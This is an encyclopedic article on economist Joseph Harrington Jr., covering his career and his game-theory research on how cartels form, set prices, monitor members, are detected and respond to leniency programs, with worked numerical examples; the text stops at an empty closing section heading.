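# Joseph E. Harrington Jr., economist of cartels and collusion

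## Harrington's career and the economics of collusion

Joseph E. Harrington Jr. (born 1957) is an economist at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, where he holds the Patrick T. Harker professorship. He studies collusion, in which firms keep prices above the competitive level by rewarding rivals that keep prices high and punishing those that do not. According to a biography by the consultancy BRG, he has written more than a hundred articles aimed at understanding the collusive practices that firms have used, finding observable markers of them, and designing policy to detect and deter them.

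Harrington took a BA at the University of Virginia in 1979 and a PhD in economics at Duke University in 1984. That July he joined Johns Hopkins University as an assistant professor and stayed for twenty-eight years. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) dates his promotion to associate professor to 1990 and to full professor to 1994. He founded the university's master's programme in applied economics in 1997 and ran it, with a short break, until he left. He chaired the economics department from 2007 to 2012. He spent 1991–92 at Northwestern University's business school, the second half of 1997 in Barcelona, and 2005–06 at Harvard as a visiting professor.

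Harrington moved to Wharton in September 2012 and chaired its Department of Business Economics and Public Policy from 2018 to 2024. Ulrich Doraszelski, with whom he has written on network effects, now chairs the department. Wharton's *Faculty Profiles* still listed Harrington among the standing faculty, not the emeritus professors, in 2026.

Alongside these posts, he co-edited the *RAND Journal of Economics*, a leading journal on industries and regulation, from 1999 to 2008, and became an editor of *Economics Letters* in 2017. In 2012–13 he was president of the Industrial Organization Society, whose members are economists who study how markets and firms work. His prizes reflect a change of field. In 1990 he won the Duncan Black Award for the best article in *Public Choice*, a journal on the economics of politics. In 2018 he won an Antitrust Writing Award for his proposal for a structural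 remedy for illegal collusion. Johns Hopkins named an undergraduate award after him when he left.

### From entry deterrence and elections to cartels

Harrington's first articles were in game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Several dealt with entry deterrence, or how established firms keep newcomers out of a market. In a 1986 article in *Econometrica*, he analyzed limit pricing, where an incumbent sets its price to discourage entry, in the case where the newcomer does not know what its own costs would be. Other articles concerned bargaining among players who dislike risk.

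From about 1990 he applied the same tools to politics. He wrote on the power of the proposer when a group sets its own agenda, on whether wanting re-election makes politicians keep their campaign promises, and, with Gregory Hess, on positive and negative campaigning. In several papers around 2000, he examined when social systems favour rigid people over flexible ones. One of these, written with S. Brock Blomberg and published in the *American Economic Review*, applied the idea to extremists and moderates in the US Congress.

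In a third line of work, Harrington used computer simulation. With Myong-Hun Chang, his most frequent co-author, he modelled organisations as populations of agents that adapt. Their 2000 article in *Management Science* modelled a retail chain this way and compared centralised with decentralised control. A later one, in the *American Journal of Sociology*, followed the spread of knowledge through a social network whose links the agents form themselves. Chang later worked with him on cartels too. Harrington returned to simulated agents that learn by trial and error in his writing on pricing algorithms, software that sets or recommends a firm's prices.

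Harrington's work on collusion began with his first published article, in 1984, which examined how members of a cartel, a group of firms that collude under an agreement, might compete with one another as a signal to deter entrants. In 1989 he wrote about collusion between firms that differ in patience, and in 1991 he and John Haltiwanger wrote about how fluctuations in demand affect collusion. He then dropped the subject, or at least the words "cartel" and "collusion", which appear in none of the article titles on his list between the end of 1991 and the middle of 2003.

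When Harrington returned to collusion, he studied a different question. The titles of his early papers refer to firms, entry and demand, while those from 2003 to 2005 refer to antitrust laws and, repeatedly, "the presence of an antitrust authority". Wherever price-fixing is illegal, a cartel has to worry about discovery as well as cheating by its members, which changes its pricing problem.

His National Science Foundation grants shifted to cartels at about the same time. In the late 1990s the foundation funded his work on rigidity and flexibility in social systems, and from 2000 to 2002 his computer models of organisations. It then gave him $258,862 in 2002 for "The Effects of Antitrust Laws on Cartel Pricing", $238,379 in 2005 for "Fighting Hard Core Cartels", and $304,744 in 2013 for "Cartel Birth, Death, and Detection". In *Recent Published and Forthcoming Papers*, a list on his website,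 Harrington credits one of these three grants for most of the cartel papers from 2003 to 2019.

Harrington's turn to collusion can fairly be dated to 2002, though he kept publishing on other subjects. His network article in the *American Journal of Sociology* appeared in 2005, and in 2007 he was still publishing on organisations and, with two co-authors, on whether left-handed people earn more or less than right-handed ones. His public lectures are a better sign of his shift in focus. His *Presentations*, which begins in 2005, is almost entirely about collusion. The earliest entry is "The Collusion Chasm", a keynote given on Capri about the gap between antitrust practice and economic theory.

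### The textbooks

Many students will have first encountered Harrington through *Economics of Regulation and Antitrust*, the textbook he wrote with W. Kip Viscusi and John Vernon. It came out in 1992, when he was an associate professor, and has gone through five editions. The book examines what governments do to markets and whether they should. The first half covers antitrust, the American name for competition law. The fourth edition (2005) starts with oligopoly (a market with few sellers) and collusion, then covers mergers, monopolisation and price discrimination. It then turns to the regulation of industries such as electric power and cable television, where one supplier may be cheaper than several.

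The textbook is written for undergraduates. The fourth edition runs to more than 900 pages, but Viscusi and colleagues keep the harder material self-contained so that teachers can skip it, and they end each chapter with problems. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Readings* lists the third edition as the main text for an MIT course. David Sappington replaced Vernon for the fifth edition. In it, Viscusi, Harrington and Sappington (2018) spend less space than is usual on institutions and more on the underlying economics, and use case studies to illustrate the principles. They added the European Commission's competition cases, the investigations of Microsoft and Google, the Dodd-Frank financial reforms and climate policy.

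Harrington wrote *Games, Strategies, and Decision Making* alone, for a wider audience. It first appeared in 2009, and a second edition followed a few years later. The publisher describes it as suitable for courses for students majoring in economics, business, political science and international relations, and says other undergraduates can follow it too. The book introduces the core concepts of game theory with minimal mathematics, using examples from history, fiction and sport as well as business.

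Harrington taught a Wharton course that, according to Wharton's *Joseph Harrington* page, applied game theory to bargaining, managers' pay, traffic congestion, corruption and steroid use in sport. Students took part in experiments and formed teams to compete in a simulated industry. His research books, including *The Theory of Collusion and Competition Policy* (2017), are for specialists.

### How two rivals can keep prices high

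Harrington describes collusion as a pattern of conduct that gives rivals a reason to keep their prices up. The result is what economists call a supracompetitive price, one above the level that would prevail if firms did not coordinate. Economists distinguish this from a price that is merely high, since a firm with a popular product or few close rivals may charge well above cost without any help from its competitors. Harrington uses a small worked example to show how firms can sustain collusion.

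The example comes from Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). Two firms, A and B, sell the same product; they might be online booksellers with the same stock. Each firm chooses a high or low price at the same time as the other. The table gives their profits, with A's first.

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
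| **A prices low** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each firm earns 3 if both price high and 2 if both price low. A firm that undercuts a high-priced rival takes much of the rival's business and earns 4, leaving the rival with 1.

If the firms meet only once, A does better with a low price whether B prices high (4 against 3) or low (2 against 1). The same goes for B, so both price low and earn 2. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which each firm does the best it can given what the other does. It is also the ordinary competitive outcome, but both firms would earn more if both priced high, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

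Real competitors meet repeatedly, usually with no known last day. This can raise prices if firms use strategies in which today's price depends on yesterday's, because a firm's choice now then affects what its rival does later. Repetition alone is not enough. If B will charge the low price every period whatever happens, A can do no better than charge it too.

Harrington's example of such a strategy is "punish T times". A firm that follows it starts with the high price and keeps charging it until either firm charges the low price. The firm then charges the low price for the next T periods before returning to the high one. Any later deviation from the high price triggers another T periods of low prices.

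Would A want to follow this strategy if it expected B to? If A sticks to the high price, it earns 3 in every period. If it undercuts today it earns 4, but B then prices low for T periods, and A's best reply in each of those is to price low as well and earn 2. After that both return to the high price, and A's profits are the same as if it had never strayed. Only the first T + 1 periods matter, therefore, and A will stay in line if

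3 × (T + 1) > 4 + 2 × T,

which simplifies to T > 1. Undercutting brings a single gain of 4 − 3 = 1. Each period of punishment costs 3 − 2 = 1. The punishment has to last longer than the first number divided by the second, (4 − 3)/(3 − 2), or one period. With exactly one period A breaks even, earning 6 over two periods either way. With two periods it earns 9 by staying in line and 8 by cheating, so two periods are enough.

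The general formula likewise divides the extra profit from undercutting by the profit that each period of punishment takes away. Counterintuitively, fiercer competition makes collusion easier to sustain in this model, because a return to competition takes away more profit. If the profit from competing were 2.5 instead of 2, punishment would cost a cheat only 0.5 a period and would have to last more than two periods.

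For simplicity, Harrington adds up profits as though money next year were worth as much as money today. Strictly, this does not work over an endless future, because any stream of positive profits then adds up to infinity. He acknowledges this in a footnote and gives the usual fix, a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, which is the value today of a dollar received next period. His results hold when δ is close to 1.

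With discounting, A will keep to the collusive price only if δ + δ² + … + δ^T > 1 over T periods of punishment. At δ = 0.8, two periods are still enough, because 0.8 + 0.64 is 1.44. At δ = 0.6, it takes three. At 0.5 or below, the sum never exceeds 1 however long the punishment lasts, so no threat of future low prices will stop a firm from undercutting. A period is the time a rival needs to notice a price cut and respond, so δ is much closer to 1 for firms that can watch each other's prices daily than for firms that find out once a year.

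The model assumes that each firm sees the other's past prices without error, which real colluders often cannot do. It also has an equilibrium in which both firms charge the low price in every period, since neither has a reason to change its price alone. The algebra shows that high prices can last once each firm expects the other to play "punish T times". It does not explain how the firms come to expect this, and whether they have broken the law depends on how they did.

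### Cartels, tacit collusion and Section 1

The most direct way for firms to collude is to talk. Managers meet or telephone, agree on a price and make clear what will happen if anyone breaks the agreement. Firms that do this form a cartel. In *Detecting Cartels*, a 2004 draft reviewing ways to find cartels, Harrington assumed that cartels coordinate through some form of direct communication.

The alternative is tacit collusion, in which firms reach the same arrangement without express communication, by watching and responding to each other's conduct. In the example, A might raise its price and wait. It would earn 1 instead of 2 in every period until B followed. B would earn 4 in the meantime, so it might take its time, or it might misread the move. By talking, the firms avoid that loss and much of the uncertainty. Once both charge the high price, though, a tacit arrangement and a cartel can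 look exactly alike from outside, with the same prices, profits, and harm to customers.

American law treats them very differently. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 declares illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce among the several States". The Supreme Court narrowed this to unreasonable restraints in *Standard Oil* (1911), and courts have since treated "contract, combination or conspiracy" as a single concept, agreement. Competitors violate Section 1 when they agree to restrict competition. They do not violate it by charging a high price or by independently following a rival's increase.

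An agreement in this sense does not have to be written down or even stated explicitly. Courts look for a "meeting of minds", a shared understanding that the firms will hold back from competing. But to find that one exists, they generally want evidence of an overt act of communication, which tacit collusion usually does not leave.

Harrington thinks this emphasis on communication makes sense, even though communication is secondary to collusion as he defines it. Outsiders can see prices but not the scheme of reward and punishment behind them, which is in the managers' heads. If A undercuts B in the example and both then charge the low price for two periods, an outsider cannot tell from those prices whether B is punishing A or merely competing. A court that inferred collusion from prices alone would run a high risk of condemning firms that had acted independently. Records of a meeting or call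 can help it find out why the managers priced as they did.

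## How cartels form, set prices and are detected

Real cartels have more to settle than the two identical firms in the repeated game. In *Cartel bargaining and monitoring*, Levenstein and Suslow write that a cartel must agree on terms, enforce them against members who cheat, and keep new firms out. Members also have to avoid discovery.

In his lecture slides *Theory of Collusion*, Harrington (2015) remarked that if firms colluded whenever it raised their profits, there would be more collusion than there appears to be. He asked whether expected penalties or the difficulty of coordinating explained the difference.

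### Which firms join

Many cartels leave out part of their industry. The five members of the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s made about 60% of world output, and no Chinese producer belonged. Bos and Harrington (2010), in *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms*, asked which firms would choose to join a cartel when firms differ in size.

In their model, firms make the same product at the same unit cost and differ only in capacity, the most each can produce. Cartel members divide sales in proportion to capacity, and if any member undercuts the agreed price, collusion ends for good. No firm is big enough to supply the whole market at the monopoly price. If any one firm closed, the others could meet all demand at a price equal to cost, so without a cartel no firm earns a profit.

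Firms outside the cartel benefit from the "umbrella" of its price. They price just below it and sell everything they can make, while the members serve the remaining customers and leave capacity idle. When a firm joins, the cartel controls more capacity and its price rises, but the firm has to cut its own sales.

One of Bos and Harrington's examples, scaled up by 100, shows the trade-off. Eight firms have capacities of 40, 40, 20, 20, 20, 10, 10 and 10. Production costs nothing, and at a price of p customers buy 100 − p units. If the two largest firms form a cartel, the other six sell all 90 units they can make, which leaves 10 − p for the cartel. The cartel earns the most by charging 5. If a firm with a capacity of 20 joined, the outsiders would sell 70 units, and the cartel would charge 15 and sell 15 units. The new member would sell a fifth of those, or 3 units, compared with 20 if it stayed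 out. The table also shows the choice two firms of that size would face if they merged.

| | Market price | Firm's sales | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capacity 20, stays out** | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| **Capacity 20, joins** | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| **Merged firm, capacity 40, stays out** | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| **Merged firm, capacity 40, joins** | 25 | 8.3 | 208 |

The firm with a capacity of 20 stays out of the cartel, but the merged firm joins, and the price rises from 5 to 25. The two original members earn much less than the outsiders, yet neither wants to leave. If one left, the outsiders could make 130 units, more than customers would take even at a price of zero, and collusion would be worthless.

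Bos and Harrington call a cartel stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. They prove that larger firms have a stronger incentive to join, that a small enough firm never joins, and that if firms are patient, there is a stable cartel of the largest firms.

Allowing for cartels that include only some firms changes which mergers should worry a competition authority. Earlier models assumed that every firm belonged to the cartel, and in them a merger mattered only if it changed the size of the largest or smallest firm. Bos and Harrington simulated 100,000 random markets for each industry size from five to ten firms. With nine firms, mergers between two of the middle three raised prices most, while mergers among the three largest had no effect. With five firms, merging the two smallest raised prices most.

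The results depend partly on the rule for sharing sales. A cartel could attract an outsider by offering it more than its proportional share. Bos and Harrington reply that the offer might have to be unreasonably large. In the example after the merger, a firm with a capacity of 20 would need at least 41% of the cartel's sales to join, over twice what each partner with a capacity of 40 would get. Such an offer would also encourage existing members to renegotiate their own quotas.

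Large firms that refuse to join a cartel are harder to explain. Powerpipe, a sizable Swedish producer, stayed out of the Danish cartel in district heating pipes. Zhao (2016) raised this objection in *Endogenous Cartel Formation with Free Market Entry and Firm Heterogeneity* and let firms choose their capacity. In Zhao's model, firms of middling productivity can be the only ones that gain from joining.

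Enforcement also affects which firms belong to a cartel. In *Competition Policy and Cartel Size*, Bos and Harrington (2014) found that a competition authority makes the most inclusive stable cartels smaller, because small firms drop out. The least inclusive stable cartels can shrink or grow, and if they grow, the price can rise.

### How members check on each other

Once cartel members have divided the market, they need to know whether everyone is keeping to the agreement. For *How Do Cartels Operate?* (2006), Harrington studied about twenty cartels through European Commission decisions. He found that members monitored prices and, more importantly, sales.

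The lysine cartel, whose five members made an additive for animal feed, gave each firm a sales quota. Every month the firms reported their sales by telephone or mail to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto, who prepared a "scorecard" for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had sold less than theirs. In the citric acid cartel, an executive of Hoffmann-La Roche collected the figures and Swiss auditors checked them. At a meeting in November 1991, the members decided that Haarmann and Reimer should buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland. The vitamins cartels also compared sales with quotas each quarter.

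In *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011) asked why a cartel member would report its sales honestly when a higher figure costs it money. In their model, no firm can see another's prices or sales. Each firm reports its sales, then pays the others a fixed sum for every unit it reports.

Suppose each of three firms pays 2 for every unit it sells, split equally between the other two. A firm that takes a sale from a rival pays 2 and loses the 1 it would have received from that rival. Each sale therefore costs it an extra 3, so it sets its price as if its production cost per unit were 3 higher. All three firms charge more, and none gains by undercutting the others.

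A firm could still cheat by reporting one unit too few, which saves it 2. To deter this, the members make the cartel more likely to break up when total reported sales are low. Overstating sales also raises the chance of a breakup, because the total may exceed the most that customers could have bought. The drawback is that the cartel will sometimes collapse after a bad month even though everyone told the truth.

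The scheme therefore works only if demand does not fall too far too often. In the simplest version, average demand divided by the gap between maximum and average demand must exceed the number of firms minus one. If every level of demand between the minimum and maximum is equally likely, the maximum can be up to three times the minimum with three firms, twice with four, and five-thirds with five. Harrington and Skrzypacz think real cartels often meet this condition, since most sell commodities whose demand has little unexpected variation.

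The case records support most of this account, but they contain little about when a cartel would break up, the part of the model that makes firms report honestly. Some members did lie. Ajinomoto, which kept the lysine scorecard, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. The model also assumes that firms' prices affect each firm's share of demand but not total demand. That is reasonable for lysine, because it is a tiny part of the cost of feed, but less so for a cartel whose customers can turn to large suppliers outside it.

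### How the German cement cartel collapsed

Quotas also cause trouble when a firm wants to grow, because cartels often base them on past sales, which freezes the members' relative positions. In the lysine cartel, Sewon had a quota of 37,000 tons for 1994 and wanted 50,000 for 1995. When the others refused, it left the quota scheme but offered to keep cooperating on price.

In *The discontent cartel member and cartel collapse* (2015), Harrington, Hüschelrath and colleagues traced the end of the German cement cartel to a discontented member. From at least 1991, the six largest producers ran four regional cartels with quotas based mostly on past market shares or capacity. They reported their output to a trade association, which compiled the figures. One producer, Readymix, had invested heavily in a plant at Rüdersdorf, near Berlin, because it expected reunification to bring a building boom.

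Readymix's quota left the plant underused. By a rival's calculation, Readymix concealed about 4 million of the 10.4 million tons it made there from 1993 to 1997; Readymix put the excess at 2.9 million. When the other cartel members found out, Readymix compensated them and apparently went back to its quota. Demand then fell, and the number of new buildings in eastern Germany dropped from about 65,000 in 1997 to 34,000 in 2002. In November 2001 Readymix announced that it would supply its own concrete plants in southern Germany, which had been buying from the cartel there, and it began in February 2002.

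Harrington and colleagues use a version of the capacity model to explain why a firm might join a cartel and later wreck it. The firm joins in the hope that demand will grow and cheats if it does not. Rivals in the model do not know how much capacity one of the firms has. In one case, four firms share a market of 100 units equally and value next period's profit at 0.7 of today's. A quota of 25 units in every period is worth 25/(1 − 0.7), or about 83 units sold today. A firm with a capacity of 90 would rather undercut once, sell 90 and let the cartel collapse. But if demand grows by a quarter, its quota is worth about 104, so it stays.

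Harrington and colleagues also had records of about 500,000 purchases by 36 customers. Allowing for differences between buyers and sellers, they found that the price customers paid after discounts fell by about €16 a ton once the cartel broke down, from an average of about €68. Readymix cut its list price by €40, while its rivals cut theirs by only €7 and relied on bigger discounts instead. By 2003 the prices the rivals' customers paid had fallen further than Readymix's.

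A secret discount would have hidden the cheating for longer, but only buyers already negotiating with Readymix would have known about it. By cutting its list price, Readymix informed every buyer and rival at once, which makes sense for a firm that no longer expected the cartel to survive. The model fits the history well, but the price data do not test the theory itself, and Harrington and colleagues present the model only as proof that such behaviour can be rational.

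### Raising prices without raising suspicion

A cartel that can hold together still has to decide how fast to raise its price. In standard models it raises the price straight to the collusive level, but in the lysine, graphite electrode and vitamins cartels, prices climbed over time. In *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority* (2004), Harrington explained the climb by the fear of discovery.

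Harrington assumes that customers are the ones likely to become suspicious, and that price changes alarm them more than high prices do. This choice matters because, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the 2005 companion paper, *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority*, simply extending the older models over time gives a cartel that raises its price at once and then gradually lowers it, which is not what cartels do.

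In Harrington's main simulation, the competitive price is 20 and the monopoly price is 50. The added risk of detection from a price rise grows with the square of the rise. A rise of 7.5 in one period makes detection certain, while a rise of 2.5 adds a risk of about 11%. Three rises of 2.5 reach the same price with a combined added risk of about 30%. The cartel therefore raises its price slowly, giving up some early profit for a better chance of surviving. The price levels off at 37, but would reach 46 if members could not cheat on each other.

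In other cases the price rises and then falls slightly. In one simulation it climbs from 20 to more than 45 over ten periods, then falls by about a tenth of that increase. It falls because of the damages that members will owe customers if someone exposes the cartel. These damages build up with each period of overcharging, although old overcharges become harder to prove. Cheating ends the cartel's meetings and so makes discovery less likely, which gives members more reason to cheat as the potential damages grow. The cartel has to lower the collusive price to make cheating less attractive.

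In *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* (2005), Harrington found that a cartel's long-run price falls if courts multiply damages by a larger number or if detection becomes more likely, but does not depend on the size of a fixed fine. This is because, once the price has settled, raising it slightly increases damages but not the fine. A fixed fine can still slow the rise to that price or persuade firms not to collude at all.

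The same paper also finds that the cartel charges more if courts use a lower competitive price as the benchmark for damages. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at price p and the cartel charges 40. With a benchmark of 20, damages are 20 × 60 = 1,200, and raising the price to 41 adds 39. With a benchmark of 10, damages are 30 × 60 = 1,800, but the same increase adds only 29. The cartel owes more in total under the lower benchmark, but it has more reason to raise its price because each increase adds less to damages.

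Antitrust law can help a cartel hold together. Cheating usually makes prices fall, and a sudden fall can draw attention to past collusion while the members still owe damages for it. This gives them another reason not to cheat. In some of Harrington's cases, the cartel can eventually charge more than it could if price-fixing were legal.

All of this depends on how suspicion arises, which Harrington assumed rather than derived. He defends the assumption by arguing that managers who think big price changes are dangerous will avoid them, whether or not they are right. He and Joe Chen then modelled the buyers in *Cartel Pricing Dynamics with Cost Variability and Endogenous Buyer Detection* (2005), where buyers become suspicious when prices look anomalous. Martini (2005) instead proposed that cartels escape investigation mainly by showing the authority that their collusion is moderate and will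 stay so.

### Screening for cartels

Harrington distinguishes two ways to detect a cartel. One is to observe how firms coordinate, as when an insider reports their meetings. The other is to observe the results in the market, as when a customer notices odd prices. Evidence of meetings may become harder to find as firms change their methods. *The Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication*, by Grinberg and Marx, describes price-fixers moving from traditional communication to digital platforms, where there may be no meetings or written agreements to find. It is one of twelve case studies in *Cartels Diagnosed*, which Harrington edited with Maarten Pieter Schinkel. Other cases cover airlines, petrol and pharmaceuticals. Argenton (2025) reviewed the book in *World Competition* under the title *Collusion Decorticated*.

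Screening is the search for patterns that suggest a cartel and justify an investigation. Structural screening looks for industries in which cartels are likely, such as cement, which has few sellers, a standard product, high entry costs and customers who respond little to price. But these traits are the same whether or not the firms are colluding. Behavioural screening looks at what the firms do. Harrington wrote *How Do Cartels Operate?* partly to find what he calls collusive markers, features of firms' behaviour that fit collusion much better than competition.

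His models and cases suggest several markers, though each can have an innocent cause.

| Pattern | Why a cartel might produce it | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prices climb gradually, then hold steady | Sudden changes alarm customers | Input costs rise, then level off |
| Prices climb, then slip back slightly | Growing damages tempt members to cheat | Demand peaks, then eases |
| Market shares stop moving | Members set quotas from past sales | Customers rarely switch supplier |
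| Large firms leave capacity idle while small rivals run at full capacity | Outsiders price just below the cartel | Large firms have older, costlier plants |
| Firms with rising shares buy from those with falling shares | Members compensate each other | Firms cover temporary shortages |

The last pattern is especially weak evidence. Harrington and Skrzypacz note that competing producers in the markets they studied often bought from each other anyway, so these payments aroused no suspicion.

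Analysts can rule out some innocent causes by adjusting for costs and demand, as Harrington and colleagues did for cement. Other patterns are harder to explain without collusion. In the early 1990s, academics noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The dealers later settled out of court for almost $1 billion.

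Even a good screen will produce many false alarms if cartels are rare. If 20 of 1,000 markets have cartels, a screen that catches 80% of cartels and wrongly flags 5% of competitive markets will flag 16 cartels and 49 competitive markets. About three in four of the flagged markets are then competitive. That error rate is too high for a court, but the screen has narrowed the markets an authority might investigate from 1,000 to 65. Cartels can also learn to avoid a known screen, though doing so reduces their profit. The cartel in Harrington's pricing model avoids detection by raising its price slowly.

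Harrington and David Imhof discussed a newer screening method, machine learning, in *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning* (2022). Usually, an analyst gives a program past cases labelled collusive or competitive, and the program finds the combination of measures that best separates them. This combination can include many markers that are weak on their own. However, the collusive examples come from cartels already caught, and some of the markets labelled competitive may contain undetected cartels.

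### The cartels nobody finds

The rest of the evidence has the same gap. In *How Do Cartels Operate?*, Harrington warned that the cartels he studied might have been caught because they were less effective, and that authorities may prefer easy cases. There is no list of undiscovered cartels to compare with the ones he studied.

Data on the cartels that authorities catch can be misleading about how long cartels last. In a 2017 article in the *Economic Journal*, Harrington and Yanhao Wei asked how much the lifespans of discovered cartels reveal about those of cartels in general. For example, 100 cartels might include 50 that last 2 years and 50 that last 10. If each year of collusion carries a 1% chance of leaving evidence that investigators later find, investigators will discover about one of the short-lived cartels and five of the long-lived ones. Those six last 8.7 years on average, compared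 with 6 years for all 100.

If a new policy prevented all the short-lived cartels and did not affect the others, it would halve the number of cartels. But the true average duration would rise from 6 years to 10, which would look like failure. The number of discoveries would be little help either, because it would fall only from six to five. To judge such a policy, an authority needs some account of how many cartels form and how they end, including those it never discovers. Harrington and Chang set out to provide one in *Modelling the Birth and Death of Cartels with an Application to Evaluating Antitrust Policy* (2009).

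## Leniency programs, penalties and advice to authorities

An authority that cannot detect a cartel from outside can try to get a member to report it. Leniency programs reduce or waive the penalty for a member that reports the cartel and cooperates. The US Department of Justice introduced its program in 1978. In 1993 it revised the rules so that a firm could qualify even after an investigation had begun, and applications multiplied.

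### Why both firms report

Suppose a cartel between firms A and B has collapsed, and each must decide whether to apply for leniency without knowing what the other will do. The fine is 100 per firm. If neither applies, the authority has a 20% chance of convicting them, so each expects to pay 20. Any application makes conviction certain, but only the first applicant escapes the fine. If only one firm applies, it pays nothing and the other pays 100. If both apply, each has an even chance of being first and expects to pay 50. The table shows A's expected penalty.

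| | B applies | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A applies** | 50 | 0 |
| **A stays silent** | 100 | 20 |

A expects to pay less by applying, whether B applies (50 rather than 100) or not (0 rather than 20). The same is true for B, so both apply and each expects to pay 50. The program therefore raises each firm's expected cost of colluding from 20 to 50, even though one of them pays nothing. Managers who foresee this have less reason to form a cartel.

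A firm that reports a cartel that is still operating loses its collusive profits. In *Corporate Leniency Programs and the Role of the Antitrust Authority in Detecting Collusion* (2006), Harrington asked why such a firm would ever come forward when the authority suspected nothing. New managers might not want to inherit the liability, or senior managers might discover that their subordinates had been colluding. Otherwise, he expected each firm to wait until it thought another was about to report.

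### How much of the fine to cancel

Suppose the program cancels only 79% of the fine. A sole applicant then pays 21, more than the 20 it expects to pay if both firms stay silent, so neither firm has a reason to apply. If the program cancels 81%, a sole applicant pays 19, so both firms apply and each expects to pay (19 + 100)/2, or 59.5. Raising the discount from 79% to 81% therefore almost triples the expected cost of having colluded. Raising it further reduces that cost, which falls to 50 when the program cancels the whole fine.

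In *Optimal Corporate Leniency Programs* (2008), Harrington calls the jump in expected penalties the Race to the Courthouse Effect and the later decline the Cartel Amnesty Effect. The race makes collusion less attractive, while the decline makes it more attractive because members expect to pay less when the cartel ends. A third, the Deviator Amnesty Effect, arises because a firm can undercut its partners and report them at the same time. If that firm faces a 20% risk of conviction, full amnesty saves it an average of 20% of the penalty, which makes cheating more tempting.

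Most earlier models held the risk of conviction constant, so a cartel that was worth forming never had a reason to use the leniency program. Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, let the risk vary and found that the benefit of leniency to enforcement outweighs the encouragement that lower penalties give to collusion. But they allowed only two levels of risk, one of them zero, and assumed that a firm that cheated on the cartel could not be convicted. Harrington let the strength of the authority's case take any value and change over time. In his model, firms collude while the case is weak, stop when it becomes strong enough, and may then race to report.

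If amnesty is already generous, making it more generous destabilizes a cartel because it helps a firm that cheats more than one that stays loyal. The cheating firm is the only applicant, so it gets the full extra reduction in penalties immediately. A loyal member of a cartel of n firms gets only 1/n of that reduction on average, and only if the cartel later ends in a race to apply for amnesty.

If amnesty is mild, a firm that cheats on its cartel will not use it, and the best policy depends on how often the authority has a strong case. Harrington proves that full amnesty is best if strong cases are rarer than weak ones, as they plausibly are given how hard cartels are to prosecute. To construct an example in which the authority should cancel only 43% of the fine, he had to make strong cases far more common than weak ones. Even then, the chance that firms would keep colluding when investigated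 was about 0.05% under the best policy and 0.07% under full amnesty. Full amnesty was best in all 27 of the more natural cases he tried.

Joe Chen and Harrington (2007), in *The Impact of the Corporate Leniency Program on Cartel Formation*, found that partial leniency can make collusion easier than no leniency. They gave the American program as an example. A firm that receives amnesty there avoids the government's fine but still owes damages to its customers.

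Harrington's 2008 model also supports the American rule that only the first applicant receives amnesty. A firm that cheats on a working cartel and reports it is always the first applicant, so a discount for the second does not encourage cheating, and it lowers the penalties that loyal members expect. The European Union and Japan offer discounts to later applicants. These could make sense if a second witness strengthens the case, which the model rules out by assuming that one informant guarantees conviction.

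An authority with a strong enough case should refuse amnesty. In the two-firm example, a race for amnesty gives each firm an expected penalty of 50. If the authority already had a 70% chance of conviction, turning applicants away would raise that to 70. When amnesty is full, the authority should refuse it only if its chance of conviction without an informant exceeds (n − 1)/n, which is 50% for two firms and 90% for ten. An authority facing a ten-firm cartel should therefore accept an informant even when it has an 85% chance of winning without one. Accepting an informant lowers the chance that every member escapes punishment, and the prospect of a race for amnesty makes cartels less stable.

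### When firms do not know what their rivals know

In these models, either every cartel member applies for leniency or none does, but in practice one firm usually comes forward alone. In *Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information* (2013), Harrington explained this by assuming that each firm forms its own view of the authority's case. After a raid, for instance, a firm knows what investigators took from its own offices but not what they found at its rival's.

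A firm may then apply because it fears conviction, which Harrington calls the prosecution effect, or because it fears that its rival will apply first, the pre-emption effect. Suppose the program cancels 90% of the fine and A puts the risk of conviction at only 5%. If A were sure that B would stay silent, it would stay silent too, since its expected fine would be 5% of the full amount rather than 10%. But if A sees a one-in-five chance that B will apply, silence costs it an expected 24% of the full fine (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100), while applying costs 19% (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 55). A therefore applies, even though it thinks the authority's case is weak. B can follow the same reasoning, which gives each firm more reason to fear the other.

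In his 2013 model, Harrington proves that sufficiently generous amnesty, even if partial, leads both firms to apply however weak they think the case against them is. Waiving the rest of the fine then only lowers penalties. If the full fine is 100, two applicants each expect to pay 55 with a 90% reduction and 50 with full amnesty. This weakens the case for full amnesty that he made in 2008. However, the model begins after the cartel has collapsed, so it cannot show how the policy affects how many cartels form.

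The practical advice for authorities with generous programs is not to share the evidence from a raid among the firms. A reputation for strong cases also raises convictions indirectly, by making firms more willing to report. In one simulation, an authority with a strong case always wins, one with a weak case never wins without an informant, and amnesty cancels half the fine. Raising the chance of a strong case from 20% to 30% raises the chance of conviction by 13.5 percentage points. Better evidence alone could account for at most 10 of those points, and the rest comes from increased reporting.

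Harrington cites a laboratory experiment that fits the pre-emption effect. Participants colluded less when the fine was larger and detection less likely, even though the expected penalty from the authority was the same. With a larger fine, a participant loses more if a partner reports the collusion. But some participants reported even when they would not otherwise have been caught, which his theory does not explain.

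### How leniency could leave more cartels

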